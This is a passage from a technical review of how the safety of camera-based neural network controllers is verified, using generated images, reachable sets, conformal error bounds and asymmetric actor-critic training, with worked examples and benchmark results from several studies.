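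At the edges of the latent range, the generator often produced images with artefacts. Katz and colleagues therefore cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, which also reduced the set of images that the proof covers. To check how well the generator could still match the training images, they used a verifier to find the nearest generated image to each one. The cut did not increase these distances much. However, the training images all come from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway. The proof also covers only the generated images and does not account for how much they differ from the simulator's images.

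### How the computed set outgrows the real one

Consider a car that corrects half its distance p from the lane centre at each step but misreads p by an error e of up to 0.1 metres:

p(t+1) = p(t) − 0.5 · (p(t) + e).

The car starts between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from the centre, so the correction is between 0.35 and 0.65 metres. If a verifier computes this range and then subtracts it from the starting position p as if the two were unrelated, the next position lies between 0.15 and 0.85 metres. The true range is 0.35 to 0.65 metres, because a car that starts further out steers back harder.

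Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this "one-step error". (Feiyang Cai is not the Cai whose definition of a POMDP appeared earlier.) One of their remedies adds the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the bounds preserve the link between the position and the correction.

Rounding to cells adds a second error, which accumulates over time. With cells 0.4 metres wide, the true range of 0.35 to 0.65 overlaps two cells, so the verifier has to start the next step from the whole range of 0 to 0.8. That step gives −0.05 to 0.45, which overlaps three cells. If the verifier instead treats two steps as one network and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.125 to 0.375, which fits inside a single cell. Cai and colleagues call this unrolling. On the taxiing aircraft, the two remedies together reduced the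 region where the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240.

They also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must brake to a stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle ahead. A 100-by-100 grid covers gaps of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second, and the car makes 20 decisions per second. The controller receives the true speed along with a 32-by-32-pixel image, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a policy can estimate the car's speed from images.

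Without unrolling, the analysis proved nothing on the greyscale version, not even for a nearly stationary car 60 metres away. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but this is enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. Because of rounding, the analysis then treats the car as possibly anywhere in that cell. The slowest speed cell also remains possible unless braking stops the car within one step, so in the analysis the car can move forward one cell per step until it crashes.

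Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 cells safe, and simulations found crashes from 3,463 others. The remaining 3,868 cells, or 38.7 per cent, were unresolved. When Cai and colleagues reduced the rate to five decisions per second, only 3.5 per cent were unresolved. The slower controller was slightly worse, with 4.4 per cent more cells leading to simulated crashes, but it was much easier to verify because the analysis rounded less often. The number of proven cells is therefore not a good measure of how safely a controller drives.

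### A guarantee for most starting states

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), by Xinhang Ma and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses of this approach by allowing for real images that the generator cannot reproduce exactly and by replacing the grid over all starting states with a random sample.

Let f(s, w) be the image that the camera records in state s under the actual conditions w. The central assumption is

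sup over s, w of ( inf over z of ‖f(s, w) − G(s, z)‖ ) ≤ ε.

For every state and every condition that can occur, some value of z must make the generator produce an image within ε of the real one. The conditions can include rain or a worn road marking, and z need not have any recognisable meaning. Here ε limits the generator's error instead of what an adversary could do, as it did in the previous sections, but a verifier handles it in the same way, by letting every generated image change by up to ε.

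The computed set starts as the single state s₀. At each step, the new set contains every state τ(s, π(o)) for which s is in the current set and o is within ε of G(s, z) for some z. The proof that this set always contains the real state is by induction over time steps, as for TASC. If the set contains the real state at step t, the assumption places the real image within ε of a generated image for that state, so the calculation has included the real image, the policy's action and the state that follows. If every computed state up to step K is safe, so is every real one. (The printed proof omits the margin at one point and treats the real image as a generated one. The definition of the set includes the margin, so restoring it repairs the proof.)

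The calculation allows z to change freely at every step. This keeps the proof sound but makes it conservative, because it also covers runs in which the light changes from noon to dusk and back within a second.

A larger ε also weakens the result. Suppose, in the lane example, that allowing for the generator's error increases the possible misreading from 0.1 to 0.4 metres. Halving the distance at each step then brings the car to within 0.4 metres of the centre instead of 0.1. The certificate still holds if the lane boundary is 1 metre from the centre, but not if it is 0.3 metres from it.

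Ma and colleagues then draw N starting states independently from the distribution of interest and run the verifier on each. If V of them pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

P(a new start is safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

With 2,000 starts, 1,900 of them verified, and δ = 0.01, the first term is 0.95 and the second is √(5.30/4,000) = 0.036, so the bound is 0.914. The method is "semi-probabilistic" because this probability refers only to the starting state. From a start that passes, the car is safe for every sequence of images that the assumption allows. The 100 starts that failed may also be safe, since the enclosure may have been too loose.

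The formula is general but gives a weak bound when nearly all starts pass. Even if all 2,000 passed, the bound would be only 0.964. In that case, the earlier calculation for test runs without a failure gives a bound of 0.9977 at the same 99 per cent confidence.

This probabilistic guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the starts were sampled. The sample must also be independent of the policy, so designers can't reuse starts from its training.

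### Training a controller to pass

Because the verifier's bounds are differentiable, Ma and colleagues can also use them in training. They begin with an "anchor" controller, a network that learns to imitate a tuned PID controller. PID control is a standard feedback rule that reacts to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. A copy of the anchor then trains on the loss

λ₁ · (difference from the anchor's output)² + λ₂ · (|H| + |L|) / (K − 1),

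where H and L are the verifier's upper and lower limits on the distance from the lane centre over the whole run of K steps. The first term preserves the anchor's driving and the second reduces the enclosure. No reward appears in this loss, so in these experiments the method improves an imitated controller and doesn't perform reinforcement learning.

The penalty |H| + |L| equals the width of the range from L to H if the range includes the centre. Otherwise, it equals twice the distance from the centre to the range's midpoint. A car that could be anywhere from 0.4 metres left of the centre to 0.5 metres right of it therefore gets the same penalty as one that is certainly between 0.4 and 0.5 metres to the right.

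Most random starts soon become easy, so training on them teaches the controller little. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a store of hard starts. During a warm-up, they move the most difficult few per cent of each batch into the store and replace them with new random starts. Later batches mix random starts with stored ones, and the chance of drawing a stored start rises exponentially with its difficulty. A start counts as especially difficult if H or L lies outside the lane. They also raise K in stages, so the controller must first pass over a short horizon and later over longer ones.

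Ma and colleagues tested the method in three settings. They collected 20,000 labelled images for aircraft taxiing in X-Plane 11, at positions up to 10 metres from the centreline, and another 20,000 for lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, from several towns and weather conditions. The third test used a physical F1Tenth car, one tenth of full size, which follows a lane in a miniature city. They labelled 400 of its camera images by hand to adapt the CARLA generator. The lane-following generators have ten latent variables and, like the runway generator, produce greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

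In all three settings, the trained controllers performed about as well as the reinforcement-learning baselines and had considerably higher safety bounds. Part of this increase is expected because the training reduces the effect of the verifier's limitations, so a controller can get a higher bound simply by becoming easier to analyse.

Ma and colleagues give no value for ε and report no measurement of it, on simulated or real images. They say that in practice the assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently flexible generator. Both should help make ε small, but they don't show how small it is. The lack of a measurement matters most for the F1Tenth car, the only one of the three with a physical camera. Its 400 images probably lack many combinations of position, heading and background, and errors in the hand labels cause the generator to draw images for slightly wrong states.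 The safety bound for this car therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has tested on it.

### Generators without adversarial training

A cGAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so it is hard to say which conditions a range of ±0.8 represents. If the range is too wide, the verifier has to check images that no camera would record, and if it is too narrow, the verifier misses real ones.

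Geng and colleagues, in work first released in December 2025, remove the latent variables. They call their generator a deterministic world model, although it only turns the current state into an image, and they use the equations of motion to predict later states. To focus training on the parts of the image that affect the controller, they cover one patch at a time, measure how much the action changes, and give the most influential pixels the most weight in the loss. A second loss term penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images.

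On Mountain Car, a generator trained without the second term produced runs that deviated from the real ones by 3.05 per cent of the state range, almost as much as the 3.52 per cent for the cGAN, whose images were far less accurate. With the term, the deviation fell to 0.07 per cent. If the term has too much weight, however, the images deteriorate while the controller's actions remain accurate. The generator then fits one controller rather than the camera, so designers could not safely reuse it with another controller.

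Across four systems, the computed margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. The results are not fully comparable, because a generator with one image per state also covers fewer of the images the camera could produce. If the training images show a dry road at noon, the certificate does not apply to the same road at dusk.

Geng and colleagues also looked for better ways to divide the starting states. On a version of the braking car with four uncertain quantities, splitting every cell in all four dimensions left 81 per cent of the starting set undecided within the time limit. Splitting along the dimension that most changed the controller's later actions reduced this to 56 per cent. More than half of those splits were along brake strength or the deceleration without braking, which can't be seen in the first image but change the gap, and therefore the image, a few steps later.

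Estornell and colleagues (July 2025) cut the scene into objects and derive each object's movement in the image from the state, rather than learning a generator. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link rotates by the angle of the first joint. The second rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first link. They use these movements to compute linear bounds on every pixel, and then on the whole picture after the objects overlap. For a 100-by-100 colour image, bounding the picture took 4 to 26 seconds per time step, depending on the task.

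If the scene consists of flat shapes that move in the stated way, these bounds contain the true image without any assumption about a network's accuracy. That condition is plausible for the simple graphics of Acrobot but not for a street, where objects turn, cast shadows and hide one another in ways that a short list of movements cannot describe. Estornell and colleagues accept that real scenes would need a further guarantee linking the simulation to reality.

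Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restore the latent variables but give them physical meanings. In their colour version of the braking benchmark, z is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the layout of the image, while z can only rescale and shift the feature channels from which the network composes the image. This makes it possible to state which conditions a certificate covers. However, every training image needs a recorded sun altitude as well as a state. A simulator provides both, but for a real camera someone would have to measure each condition that z represents. The proof also doesn't cover rain or an unfamiliar vehicle ahead, because z represents only the sun's altitude, in one simulated town.

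The new generator is also small, with 29,000 parameters compared with 3.9 million for the colour GAN that Cai and colleagues used, and it trains in about 30 seconds. On images outside its training set, its root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the GAN. This test favoured the new model somewhat, because it received the true sun altitude for each image while the GAN ran with its latent variables at zero. The new model also had the lower error on the runway test, 0.032 compared with 0.041 for the small network of Katz and colleagues, which is about the same size. That test favoured the older network, because its training data included the test images.

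### Resolved cells are not all safe

Akinwande and colleagues also built a stronger verification procedure. It first searches for crashes by simulation. For the remaining cells, it computes enclosures forward in time and splits a cell when its enclosures are too loose. It also works backward from collisions, enclosing the states that could lead to them, and checks that the car cannot reach those states. This backward analysis proved more cells safe than any other step.

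The table gives the results for the 10,000 cells of the braking benchmark at 20 decisions per second.

| | Greyscale, 2024 | Greyscale, 2026 | RGB, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | cGAN | same cGAN | stochastic world model |
| Verified | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Unresolved | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |

The new procedure resolved every cell in the greyscale benchmark, meaning that it either verified or falsified each one. Cai and colleagues had left 38 per cent of that benchmark open. A cell is verified if the car stops in time from every state and for every value of z, and falsified if at least one start and one sequence of latent values lead to a crash. On the colour (RGB) version, the procedure resolved just over 80 per cent of the grid, verifying 47 per cent and falsifying 35 per cent. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells.

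In many of the falsified cells, no controller could prevent a crash. Full braking slows this car by 7.9 metres per second every second, so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. By this calculation, a crash is unavoidable in about 32 per cent of the grid. A falsified cell may also contain safe states, because a single failure marks the whole cell as falsified.

The complete greyscale result holds only when the cGAN's four latent variables are between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody knows what variation in light or weather this range represents. The colour result covers a recognisable range of conditions, but for a different controller from the released one. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the released controller's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one because attention layers are still hard to bound. In a test with ten hours of GPU time, they verified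 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. But the attention network estimated distances more accurately, with an average error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the convolutional one.

The procedure still requires a lot of computation. The greyscale benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on cells that the earlier method had left unresolved. Rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds could also make the verification unsound.

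### From generated images to camera images

All of these certificates describe a loop in which the generator has replaced the camera. If the generator produces images that no camera would record, the verifier may fail to certify a safe policy. More dangerously, if the generator cannot produce some image that the real camera records, the verifier may certify an unsafe policy. Suppose that in the lane example, low sun makes the controller read every position as two metres too far to the left, while the generated images never cause an error above 0.1 metres. The proof, which is valid for the generated images, shows that the car returns to the centre. But the real car, starting one metre to the right, moves to 1.5 metres, then to 1.75, and approaches 2.

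The generator is accurate enough if, for every real image, some generated image of the same state makes the controller act in the same way, even if the pixels differ. Geng and colleagues train for this directly, but they measure the average difference between actions on test images, and a small average can include a single large difference that could cause a crash. They leave transferring their certificates to the real system for future work. Akinwande and colleagues likewise state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera, and their training and test images all come from simulators.

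One could add the margin ε from Ma and colleagues' theorem to any of these proofs, but the measured errors suggest that ε would have to be large. The largest pixel error in a set of images is at least the root-mean-square error, which is 0.118, or about 30 grey levels, for the colour version of the braking benchmark. A per-pixel ε must therefore be at least that large even for the simulator's own images, unless a different sun altitude happens to give closer images. Wu and colleagues trained their highway policies to withstand pixel changes of three grey levels. On the simpler runway images, the best generator's error is about eight levels.

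Designers can estimate ε by taking new labelled images from the real camera and measuring how far each is from the nearest generated image, as Katz and colleagues did with their training images. A finite sample cannot show that this distance stays within ε for every state and condition, but it can limit how often the distance is larger. Suppose that 1,000 images, drawn at random from the policy's own runs, are all within ε. Then, with 99 per cent confidence, at most 0.46 per cent of such images are further away. The probability that a 20-step run contains at least one of these is up to 9 per cent, so the safety guarantee becomes probabilistic, like those that come from calibrated bounds on perception error.

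## Bounding perception error with labelled states

Designers can also bound perception error directly, without an image generator. They run the policy, compare each predicted state with the recorded true one, and use the differences to set a limit q on the error. They then verify only the state-based policy, whose input is the true state plus an error within that limit:

s(t+1) = τ(s(t), π_s(s(t) + e(t))), where ‖e(t)‖ ≤ q.

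This loop contains no images, so the verifier handles only a few numbers per step, regardless of the size of the camera image or perception network. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, prefer this approach to verification with an image generator. The approach requires a policy that acts on a predicted state, as in PSRL, and the proof is only as good as q.

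### A fixed error radius

The simplest assumption is that the error never exceeds a known radius ε. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, design controllers that tolerate such an error. A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or more exactly when the state is safe. In the simplest case, the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

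dh/dt ≥ −k · h,

so h can fall only slowly as it approaches zero and never becomes negative.

Suppose a cart sets its speed u directly and must stay at least one metre from a wall. If d is the true gap, then h = d − 1 and dh/dt = −u, so with k = 0.5 the rule is u ≤ 0.5 · (d − 1). At a true gap of 12 metres, the cart may move at up to 5.5 metres per second. If the perception model predicts 14 metres, the same rule permits 6.5, which is too fast. A measurement-robust control barrier function subtracts a margin for the error. Here the rule becomes u ≤ 0.5 · (d̂ − ε − 1), where d̂ is the predicted gap and ε is the bound on its error. With ε = 2, the limit is 5.5 again. In general the margin also grows with the size of the action, because a wrong state can mean a wrong estimate of how strongly the action affects safety.

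Dean and colleagues also use the condition in reverse, to find how large an error each safe state can tolerate before the controller may have no safe action left. This tells designers where the perception model needs more data. In their simplified model, the error is at most

Lγ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training images from states within a distance γ, and L and σ are constants. If Lγ is 0.3 metres and σ is 1 metre, an error limit of 0.5 metres requires 25 nearby images, and a limit of 0.4 requires 100. They point out that machine-learning theory usually concerns average error, whereas this guarantee needs a bound at every point. It also needs each image to determine the state uniquely.

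The experiment used a simulated Segway, a perception model trained on 800 labelled images, and an assumed error radius of 0.2. An ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust one kept it inside. But the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed radius, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed radius with one that holds with a chosen probability. Designers collect N calibration errors from data that they did not use to train the perception model, sort them, and choose a failure rate α. The bound q is the error at position

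⌈(N + 1) · (1 − α)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the new error is exchangeable with the calibration errors, it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the N + 1 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition.

With 99 calibration errors and a failure rate of 10 per cent, q is the 90th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than q. This argument requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or about the network.

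If q is 0.6 metres, the designers check that the chosen action is safe for every true state within 0.6 metres of the prediction. In the earlier braking example, the car could safely coast for another step only at a true gap of 12.5 metres or more, so now it may coast only if the predicted gap is at least 13.1 metres. This margin is still too small to protect against the two-metre error that caused the crash in that example. An error that large would have to be among the 10 per cent that the bound does not cover.

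The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new errors. With 99 independent errors, about 6 per cent of calibration sets give a q that covers less than 85 per cent of new errors. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), which calibrates the obstacle regions that a robot detects, notes that conformal prediction can also give a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use. This guarantee requires a somewhat larger q.

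Small failure rates need a lot of data. The position in the list must not exceed N, so a 10 per cent failure rate needs at least 9 calibration errors, 1 per cent needs 99, and one in a million needs 999,999.

### From one image to a whole run

A perception-error bound that fails on 10 per cent of images gives little assurance over a run of 15 steps. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. That sum is 1.5 here, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The true probability may be lower, since glare that spoils one image often spoils the next, concentrating failures in a few runs, but designers cannot rely on a particular pattern.

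Reducing the failure rate at each step to about 0.67 per cent would need at least 149 calibration runs. With exactly 149, the bound at each step would be the largest error observed at that step. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) observe in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such bounds become too loose to be practical as the horizon grows.

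It is usually better to treat each run as a single data point, although the 1,485 images in 99 calibration runs then count as only 99 data points. Designers take the largest error in each run and sort these errors. If the 90th smallest is 1.1 metres, then with probability at least 90 per cent, every error in a new run is at most 1.1 metres. The car may now coast only at a predicted gap of 13.6 metres or more, but the guarantee covers all 15 steps. The errors within a run can depend on one another in any way, because only whole runs have to be exchangeable.

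Waite and colleagues use the bound on perception error to certify safety by computing worst-case reachable sets. In any run where the bound holds throughout, the true state stays inside these sets. If the sets contain no unsafe state, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The true probability may be higher, since an error above the bound doesn't always cause a safety violation.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead use a conformal guarantee for each observation to restrict an agent's actions, and apply this to a system that guides aircraft on taxiways. They also prove a bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, but for agents with perfect perception.

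In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) calibrate their error bound on the largest error in each run. Their simulated vehicle moves in a plane among circular obstacles of radius 2 and receives noisy position readings rather than images. Using 500 runs and an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, they obtain an error radius of 0.0742. They enlarge the obstacles by this radius, plus an allowance for how far the error can grow between samples, and filter the vehicle's actions to keep it outside the enlarged obstacles for 5 seconds. They report that the vehicle was safe more often than the guaranteed 95 per cent.

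The radius is small because the calibration runs used random disturbances, which mostly cancel out. The paper's model lets a disturbance accelerate the vehicle by up to 0.1 in each direction, and the velocity estimate does not correct for this. A constant push of 0.1 would make that estimate wrong by 0.5 after 5 seconds, nearly seven times the radius. The 95 per cent guarantee therefore covers random disturbances like those in calibration, but not a steady wind or an adversary.

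### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound for all states is often too conservative. Suppose the braking car misjudges the gap by up to 2.5 metres when the other vehicle is more than 20 metres away, but by only 0.4 metres when it is closer. A single bound would be close to 2.5 metres, and the car would brake much too early, even though the large errors occur only at distances where they do no harm.

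Waite and colleagues divide the states into M regions and calibrate each one separately. For each region, they take the largest error in every calibration run while the true state is in that region. Each region gets a failure rate of α/M, so by the union bound the total for the run is at most α. The union bound now sums over regions instead of steps. With more regions, the bounds can fit the errors more closely, but each region has a smaller failure rate and needs a looser bound. With seven regions, a total failure rate of 5 per cent and 1,500 runs that all visit a region, that region's bound is the tenth-largest error.

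A search algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It gives more weight to states that the system visits often and to early time steps, because an error that enters the reachable set early affects every later step. The search and the calibration of the bounds use separate runs. Otherwise, the search could fit the boundaries to the calibration errors, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

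They tested this on Mountain Car, with a perception model that predicts the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image. The controller receives the true velocity because a single image does not show it. They used 2,000 runs for calibration and a total failure rate of 5 per cent, and divided the starting positions into 200 pieces. The table shows the widest reachable set over 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long, and the average computing time per piece.

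| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Time per piece (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 |
| Bound that varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 |

With a single error bound, the verifier could not locate the car to within half the track. Using the optimised regions reduced the width of the reachable set by 88 per cent but took about five times as long, because the set splits when it crosses a region boundary and the verifier has to analyse each branch separately.

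Geng, Waite and colleagues extended the method to two-dimensional regions and let the failure rate differ between regions. They tested it on a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner using laser range measurements. The gain was small, with the car proven to stay at least 21.1 centimetres from the walls using the best region-based bounds, compared with 20.0 using the best time-based bounds. The total area of the reachable sets was almost the same, and a typical verification took over 200 hours. Regions help most when the error changes sharply with the state, as it did on Mountain Car.

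*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) uses a separate error bound for each region while the system runs. Each robot follows another and must keep it in the camera's view, but perception is least accurate near the edge of the view, where an error matters most. A single bound can be too small there and needlessly large elsewhere. Because the robot doesn't know its true state, the method assigns regions by the predicted state, both in calibration and in operation. In simulation, the robots kept formation more often and more accurately than with a single bound.

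### How accurate the labels must be

Calibration measures the distance between the prediction and the recorded state, not the true one. If the recorded state is wrong by at most w, designers can add w to the bound. With a rangefinder accurate to 0.1 metres, for example, a bound of 0.6 metres becomes 0.7 metres. This doesn't work for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. Dean and colleagues added noise of this kind to their training labels.

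A systematic error is more dangerous. Suppose someone mounts the rangefinder 0.3 metres too far back, so that it overstates every gap by that amount. A perception model trained on its readings learns the same error, so its predictions agree with the calibration labels and the measured errors look small, although every prediction is 0.3 metres too high. More data from the same sensor would not reveal the fault, so designers need an independent measurement.

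### When deployment differs from calibration

Suganda and Hu explain that, in practice, exchangeable runs must share the same controller, sensors, perception software, class of environment and distribution of starting states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract for a stated set of environments. The contract lists the possible predictions for each state and is valid only in those environments.

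Even if nothing changes between calibration and deployment, a guarantee over all runs can hold while the bound fails under one dangerous condition. Suppose it rains in 10 per cent of runs, and the bound fails in all of them but never in dry weather. The 90 per cent guarantee still holds, but a car that sets out in the rain has no protection. Designers can calibrate separately for rain if they have enough rainy runs.

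Geng, Waite and colleagues trained the perception model for their Mountain Car test on images with varied contrast, then blurred the images in every later run. Because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, the experiment shows only that calibration can account for a poorly trained perception model. They say it shows whether guarantees hold under distribution shift, but it does not test what happens if the blur first appears after calibration.

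Changing the policy also changes the perception errors. A car may never come within 10 metres of another vehicle during calibration. If further reinforcement learning makes it drive closer, it will receive close-up images that the calibration runs did not contain, and the old bound will no longer apply. Bounds for separate regions don't solve this. Geng, Waite and colleagues merge any region that no run visited with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. The resulting bound is valid for the policy they calibrated, which rarely enters the unvisited region, but it could be badly wrong for a new policy. Waite and colleagues leave calibration with data from a different controller to future work.

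The bound can change the policy, because a larger radius makes the car keep more distance, which changes the images it receives. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. In their example, the radius did not affect the errors, because the control input affects the true and estimated states equally and cancels out. With a camera, the errors would generally change, so the final calibration needs new runs with the controller the designers will deploy.

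Simulated images can make the bound too small if they are sharper or more uniform than real ones. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust conformal prediction for this problem, which enlarges the bound to allow for a limited difference between the simulated and real distributions. If the probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points between simulated and real runs, a bound that holds in 95 per cent of simulated runs will hold in at least 92 per cent of real ones. But designers need labelled real runs to justify the 3-point limit, and with enough of those they could calibrate the bound on them directly.

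Calibrating on real runs is more practical here than for TASC, because designers need images only from runs that took place. A hundred drives on a test track with an accurate rangefinder can support a 90 per cent guarantee for similar drives. However, these drives must use the policy being certified, which has no guarantee yet, so they need a safety driver or soft obstacles.

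## Training with a critic that sees the true state

Error bounds require a policy that acts on a predicted state, but designers can also use the true state to train a policy that maps images directly to actions. In actor-critic learning, an algorithm trains the policy network, or actor, together with a critic network that estimates how much future reward the policy will collect. Only the policy runs after training, so the critic can receive information the policy lacks, including the true state. An actor-critic method is called asymmetric when its critic receives such information.

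### One training update

To account for safety, the algorithm uses a reward critic V_r and a cost critic V_c, which estimates future cost. If entering the unsafe set costs 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, V_c estimates the probability of a violation. The designers set a limit d on the expected cost per episode, and a Lagrange multiplier λ converts cost into units of reward.

Each recorded step supplies the true state s, the history h of observations and actions, the chosen action, its reward r and cost c, and the next state s′ and history h′. The update has four parts:

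1. Compute how far the step differed from what each critic predicted:
   δ_r = r + V_r(h′, s′) − V_r(h, s)
   δ_c = c + V_c(h′, s′) − V_c(h, s)
2. Adjust the critics to reduce δ_r² and δ_c².
3. Make the action more likely after history h if δ_r − λ · δ_c is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
4. After a batch of episodes, replace λ with max(0, λ + μ · (average cost − d)), where μ is a step size.

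For example, the braking car might be at a true gap of 12 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, where coasting for one more step makes a violation unavoidable. If the policy coasts here with probability 0.4 and otherwise brakes safely to a stop, V_c is 0.4. When the car coasts, V_c rises to 1, so δ_c is 0.6. The step earns a reward of 1 while V_r falls from 6 to 5.3, so δ_r is 0.3. With λ = 2, the total is 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, and the update makes coasting less likely. If λ were below 0.5, the update would make coasting more likely.

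With a limit of 5 per cent and μ equal to 10, λ rises from 2 to 2.7 if 12 per cent of the episodes in the batch end in a violation. When the average cost falls below the limit, λ falls too, so training does not keep reducing violations further than the limit requires.

Without the true state, the cost critic would have to learn to estimate the other vehicle's distance from images before it could learn that 11 metres is too close.

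### Why the state alone is not enough

The simplest asymmetric critic receives only the state. Its estimates can be wrong when the policy has a memory. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden from the camera behind a parked van. In half of the runs that reach this state, an earlier image showed the pedestrian walking there, so the policy slows down and the expected cost is 0. In the other half, no image showed the pedestrian, so the policy keeps its speed and 40 per cent of the runs end in a collision, for an expected cost of 0.4. The state is the same in both cases, so a state-only critic learns the average cost of 0.2, which is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

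Because of this error, the critic also gives the policy no credit for gathering information. A car could move sideways early enough to get the pedestrian on camera and then return to its lane, which would reduce the expected cost from 0.4 to 0. But the critic's estimate behind the van is 0.2 whether or not the car has done this.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that state-only critics are biased in general. Two histories can give the same belief about the state but cause the policy to act differently and have different values. Averaging a state-only value over that belief gives the same number for both histories, so it must be wrong for at least one. They also show that a state-only value may not be well defined, because it depends on how often each history leads to the state, and this probability doesn't exist unless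 the time step is fixed. In practice, the critic's target changes with each new batch of training data.

If the policy uses only the latest image, and that image depends only on the current state, the state's value is well defined but can still be biased. In an example from Baisero and Amato, a good state always produces a good image, while a bad state produces a good or a bad image with equal probability. The state never changes, and both states are equally likely at the start. The policy earns 1 at each step where the latest image is good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the good state has a value of 10 and the bad state a value of 5. After one good image, the state is good with probability 2/3, so the average of the state values is 8.33. The true value is 8.5, because the good image guarantees that the policy earns 1 at this step even in the bad state.

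The bias disappears for such a policy if each state produces exactly one image and each image comes from exactly one state. The proof uses only the first condition. So even if several states produce the same image, a state-only critic is unbiased in the deterministic model of Wu and colleagues, where the policy acts only on the latest image.

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs each. In Heaven-Hell, one exit gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the agent can find out which is which by visiting a priest in a dead end. The critic that saw only the state gave the fork between the exits the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, and the policy never learned the task. This critic was competitive in only one of the eight tasks.

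### Adding the history or the policy's memory

Baisero and Amato's remedy is a history-state critic, V(h, s). It takes both inputs because the policy acts on the history, while the environment's response depends on the state. Averaged over the states that are possible given h, V(h, s) equals the true value of the history, so the policy update has the correct expected value. Policies trained with this critic did at least as well as those trained with the others on nearly every task, and they were the only ones that learned the two versions of Heaven-Hell.

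Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps because it is a useful summary of a long history, which the critic would otherwise have to learn. The state does not give the policy a better target, since an exact value of the history alone would give the same expected update. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) also combines the state with the policy's summary of its history. Its privileged information can come from additional sensors during training, so the method does not depend on a simulator.

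A history-state critic needs its own recurrent network to process the history h, in addition to the policy's. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second network is unnecessary. Let z be the policy's memory, the list of numbers that it updates after each observation and uses to choose actions. The next action depends on h only through z. The next state depends on the current state s and that action, and the next observation depends on the next state. The new memory depends on z, the action and the new observation. By induction, s and z determine the probabilities of everything that follows, so V(s, z) equals V(h, s).

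The proof requires the memory update to be deterministic and the state to include everything that affects the environment. The memory alone would not be enough, because two histories can produce the same memory z while the environment is in different states. In practice, Louette and colleagues prevent the critic's loss from changing the policy's memory network, because such changes can destabilise training.

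The critic was tested on a simulated quadrotor that has 10 seconds to get within 20 centimetres of another quadrotor, using 64-by-64-pixel images. Training was faster than with the history-state critic, and the final reward was at least as high. The critic had a marginal advantage over the biased state-only critic in an arena with a wall that could hide the other drone, and none in an open arena. With every critic that learned the task, about 35 to 40 per cent of episodes in the walled arena ended with the pursuer hitting the wall. The reward penalised these crashes, but there was no separate limit on them.

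### How much the privileged critic helps

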